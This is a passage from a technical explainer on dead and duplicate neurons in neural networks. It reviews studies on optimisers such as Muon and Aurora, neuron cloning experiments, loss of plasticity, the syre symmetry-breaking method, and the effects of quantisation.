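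Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, also counted dead neurons in models with smooth activation functions, which rarely output exactly zero. They called a neuron in these models dead if its output stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 throughout their data.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
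| Phi-2 | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B) | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The last three rows are evidence against a general tendency for training to switch neurons off. Singh and Sajjad suggest that these models have few dead neurons because they use SiLU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU.

SiLU does not always prevent the problem, however. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) found many dead neurons in SiLU models they had trained with the optimiser Muon. They also examined two open models from other developers who had used Muon. They called a neuron dead if it had very little influence on the updates and its activations were below 5% of the layer's median size.

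- In Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, 5,633 of 524,288 neurons were dead on web text, or about 1.1%. They were concentrated in the early layers, and after the tenth layer the share stayed below 0.1%.
- In Laguna-XS.2, with 33.4 billion parameters, 2,341 of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer were dead, or 28.6%.

Nearly the same neurons were dead on web text, code and mathematics, so they had not simply specialised in one kind of text. Dewulf and colleagues call these counts preliminary because, once training has ended, a dead neuron is hard to tell from one that represents a stable feature.

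Dewulf and colleagues trace the dead neurons to the way Muon computes updates. Muon takes a matrix of recent gradients, with one row per neuron, and makes all its singular values equal. If a neuron's row has length ε and the smallest singular value of the matrix is s, the neuron's row in the update has length at most ε/s. A neuron with a small gradient can therefore receive a small update, learn little and continue to receive small gradients. This happens only in matrices with more rows than columns, because an exact Muon update gives every row of a wide matrix the same length. The later layers of Laguna-XS.2 use many small subnetworks with wide matrices, and they found no dead neurons there.

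Their own optimiser, Aurora, also equalises the rows of tall matrices. It prevented neuron death in all their experiments and reached a lower validation loss than Muon, with a larger advantage in wider layers. The dead neurons under Muon were therefore wasted capacity that a change of optimiser could avoid, rather than a sign that the network needed fewer neurons.

A training penalty can also switch neurons off. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes models trained with a penalty on the size of activations, which saves computation by making more activations zero. At the recommended strength, more than 30% of neurons were inactive throughout a training step of about a million tokens, and stronger penalties increased that share.

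None of these studies compares its counts with those of an untrained network. Dewulf and colleagues' comparison of optimisers is more informative about causes, because it changes only one part of training.

The counts are also weak evidence about measure-zero sets. The parameters that make a ReLU neuron dead fill a region with volume. In the gated layers of newer models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, after passing one of them through a smooth activation function. Such a neuron can be nearly silent because the weights of one sum are close to zero, which puts it near a measure-zero set, or because the activation function suppresses its signal on all the data, which can happen throughout a region with volume. The published counts do not separate these cases.

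A neuron that outputs zero on most inputs is not necessarily dead. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that, on average, 92.7% of activations were zero in Nemotron-H-8B, a model whose neurons output the square of a ReLU. This could happen even if every neuron responded to about 7% of the tokens. In a smaller model, the share of zeros rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%. The increase from this baseline shows that training made neurons more selective, but not that it made any of them redundant.

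### Near-duplicate neurons in language models

Singh and Sajjad also looked for neurons with similar outputs. They recorded activations on a set of yes-or-no questions and counted pairs of neurons whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.8 in absolute value. Phi-2 had 907,352 such pairs and Llama-2-7B had 21,644. A layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons, so even if the count covers only the three layers they studied, fewer than one pair in 8,000 was this strongly correlated.

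These pairs need not be close to exact clones. Two neurons can be correlated because they respond to different features that tend to occur together. Correlation also ignores scale, so neurons that are almost silent can still be correlated. Neurons in an untrained network can be correlated too, because they receive the same inputs, and Singh and Sajjad did not measure how often this happens. Still, a uniform pressure towards duplicates would not easily explain the large difference between the two models.

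A direct test would compare neurons' incoming and outgoing weights, as Chen and colleagues did for image classifiers, then count the pairs of neurons with similar weights and compare that count with the one for random networks. No such count for a current large language model appears to be public.

### Cloning neurons on purpose

Experiments can also place a network on a special set and test whether training moves it off. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs (passes through the data), then doubled their width by copying every hidden unit. They rescaled the weights so that each copy had the same activations as its original. The enlarged networks then trained for another 500 epochs, while the originals continued training alongside them for comparison.

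Two measures tracked what happened to the copies:

- The *cloning R² score* is the share of the variation in the units' activations that the average of each pair explains. It is 1 if the copies agree perfectly. Two unrelated units with equal variance still score about 0.5, because their average explains half of their variation, so the chance level here is well above zero.
- The *effective rank* of a layer's activations is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is each singular value's share of the total. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, and shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.38. Copying every unit does not change it.

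Under SGD, the copies stayed together and the enlarged network behaved like the narrow one. The copies also stayed together under Adam, in both fully connected networks and vision transformers. Theory predicts this for exact copies, and it held through 500 epochs of ordinary training on a computer.

Joudaki and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to the gradients, in proportion to the gradient's norm. In fully connected networks, a single step with a noise level of 0.01 was enough to start separating the copies. Noise at this level can be larger than the gradient itself, because each weight gets its own noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the gradient's norm. Over a million weights, the noise's norm is about ten times the gradient's.

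Dropout also let the copies become different, because it switches off one copy while the other stays active. Vision transformers, by contrast, stayed near the special set after a small disturbance moved them off it.

These results are consistent with the theory of gradient noise, because independent noise and dropout, unlike ordinary SGD noise, can separate identical neurons. The escapes suggest that the clones in the fully connected networks were at a saddle rather than in an attracting set. But Joudaki and colleagues created the clones themselves, so the experiment does not show that training would have produced them.

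Their theory also covers clones whose individual weights differ. Suppose neurons A and B in one layer always output the same value h. They connect to neurons C and D in the next layer as follows.

| | To C | To D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| From B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | |

C and D both receive 4h, so they have the same output if their other inputs and biases match. If they also affect the rest of the network equally, all four weights have the same gradient. SGD then changes the weights by equal amounts, so the totals stay equal and the difference between 1 and 3 is preserved. Such networks form an invariant set of measure zero, which is larger than the set of exact copies. A search for neurons with nearly equal weights would miss these clones, but a comparison of activations would find them.

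Joudaki and colleagues mention weight decay as a possible way to break such clones. But under SGD, uniform decay multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the totals stay equal and the clones persist.

### Clones and loss of plasticity

A network loses *plasticity* when, after some training, it learns new tasks less well than a freshly initialised network would. Joudaki and colleagues propose that it does so when training traps it near sets of cloned or frozen units. (A frozen unit has an activation function with zero slope on every input, so its incoming weights no longer change.)

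The experiments used Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Networks learned 40 tasks in sequence, each with five new classes and 500 training steps. A unit counted as dead if its output was almost exactly zero on more than 95% of examples, and two units counted as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their activations exceeded 0.95. In fully connected, convolutional, residual and transformer networks, the share of dead or duplicate units rose during training while accuracy on the training data fell. Normalisation layers, which keep the inputs to each activation function in a moderate range, generally reduced both problems.

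The measurements start at the beginning of training, so they show that the dead or duplicate units arose during training. But the test for duplicates is loose, because it does not subtract each unit's average activation. Two units whose outputs vary independently around 10 with a standard deviation of 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, although neither could replace the other. The parameters that produce dead units may also occupy a region with nonzero volume. So the results link reduced diversity to poorer learning, but they do not show that the networks had approached a measure-zero set.

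Another experiment tested whether a network can recover. A small network learned a slowly changing function from five million examples, one at a time. Training used SGD for the first half, and the network's effective rank fell while its error rose. Training then switched to continual backpropagation, a method that regularly gives little-used neurons new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. The effective rank rose again and the error fell. Wider networks had more duplicate features under SGD, which suggests that spare capacity alone does not protect plasticity.

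Continual backpropagation replaces both dead and duplicate neurons, so the recovery does not show which kind caused the problem. Dropout separated artificial clones, but in this task it sometimes made learning worse.

### Removing the symmetries

If symmetries cause networks to collapse, breaking the symmetries should prevent it. Ziyin and colleagues do this with a method called *syre*, which minimises

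L(θ + θ₀) + γ‖θ‖²,

where θ₀ is a small random vector that stays fixed during training. The network uses the weights θ + θ₀, so weight decay pulls each of them towards its own small random value instead of zero. Two clones therefore feel slightly different pulls and separate. The offset does nothing without weight decay, since it would only shift the whole loss function.

Ziyin and colleagues prove that this removes every mirror symmetry with probability one if there are countably many. Rotation symmetries produce infinitely many mirror symmetries, and removing them also requires decay coefficients that differ slightly between weights.

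In one test, fully connected networks started with some of their hidden neurons identical. Networks trained with ordinary SGD or Adam stayed trapped in that state, and those with more identical neurons ended with a higher loss. With syre, the number of identical neurons at the start did not affect the result.

The benefits in practical tasks varied. In self-supervised learning, a ResNet-18 learned features of CIFAR-100 images without labels. A simple classifier then used either the network's last layer or the layer before its final block. The earlier layer usually works better.

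| Method | Eigenvalues near zero | Accuracy, last layer | Accuracy, earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70% | 22.2% | 46.8% |
| Syre, offset 0.1 | 0% | 31.7% | 46.8% |
| Syre, offset 0.01 | 0% | 32.5% | 46.2% |

The first column of figures gives the share of eigenvalues below 10⁻⁵, a sign of low rank. Random offsets can lift tiny eigenvalues above this threshold without adding useful features, so the gain in accuracy is better evidence. That gain closed about two fifths of the original gap between the layers, so symmetry explains only part of the last layer's weakness.

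Syre also helped with plasticity. A convolutional network learned ten versions of a digit-recognition task, with the pixels in a different order each time. Its rank and accuracy fell under standard training but hardly changed with syre. In a simulated robot task where the friction changed every five million steps, syre preserved rank and performance, and did better than weight decay alone.

In ordinary supervised training on CIFAR-10, however, small offsets made no significant difference to the accuracy of a ResNet-18. Either symmetry did not trap the standard network much, or the resulting loss of capacity did not lower accuracy. Ziyin and colleagues did not count clones in these networks, so we cannot tell which from the accuracy figures.

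The idea that a change in architecture can remove special points dates back to at least 2018, when Emin Orhan and Xaq Pitkow published *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*. They argued that skip connections make deep networks easier to train partly because these connections break the swap symmetry within layers and make neurons less likely to fall silent and less linearly dependent. Skip connections do not prevent near-clones altogether, since Chen and colleagues found clusters of near-clones in ResNet-18, which has skip connections.

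### Compression and rounding

If training leaves networks close to much smaller ones, the trained networks should be easy to compress. Singh and Sajjad cite work by Dalvi and colleagues (2020) in which language models kept 97% of their accuracy with 10% of their neurons. But a model can have many neurons that a particular task does not need even if none of its neurons are clones or dead.

Measurements of rank give less support. At the usual weight decay, the attention products that Han and colleagues measured stayed close to full rank, and Andriianov and colleagues could compress their language model only slightly. By these measures, the models used most of their capacity. This is evidence against a strong general tendency towards low rank in language models, but the models could still contain a few clones, because a large matrix can lose several ranks and still be close to full rank.

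*Quantisation* compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Singh and Sajjad stored weights in eight or four bits instead of 16, which in most cases reduced accuracy by 1% to 4%. Some losses were much larger, such as 14% for the four-bit version of Llama-2-7B on detecting toxic comments. The share of dead neurons hardly changed in any model. The number of correlated neuron pairs fell in Phi-2 and rose slightly in Llama-2-7B, so quantisation did not consistently make neurons more alike.

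*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024) found that quantising a language model after training, which rounds its weights, does more damage the more data the model was trained on. One explanation is that longer training stores more information in the finer details of the weights, so the model tolerates less rounding error.

Like the tests for colliding prompts, though, sensitivity to rounding is poor evidence about clones. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, rounding both in the same way leaves them identical. Their errors do not average out, so a network full of clones could be just as sensitive to rounding as the smaller network it imitates. A model can also tolerate rounding without containing clones, if its loss is insensitive to small changes in many separate weights.
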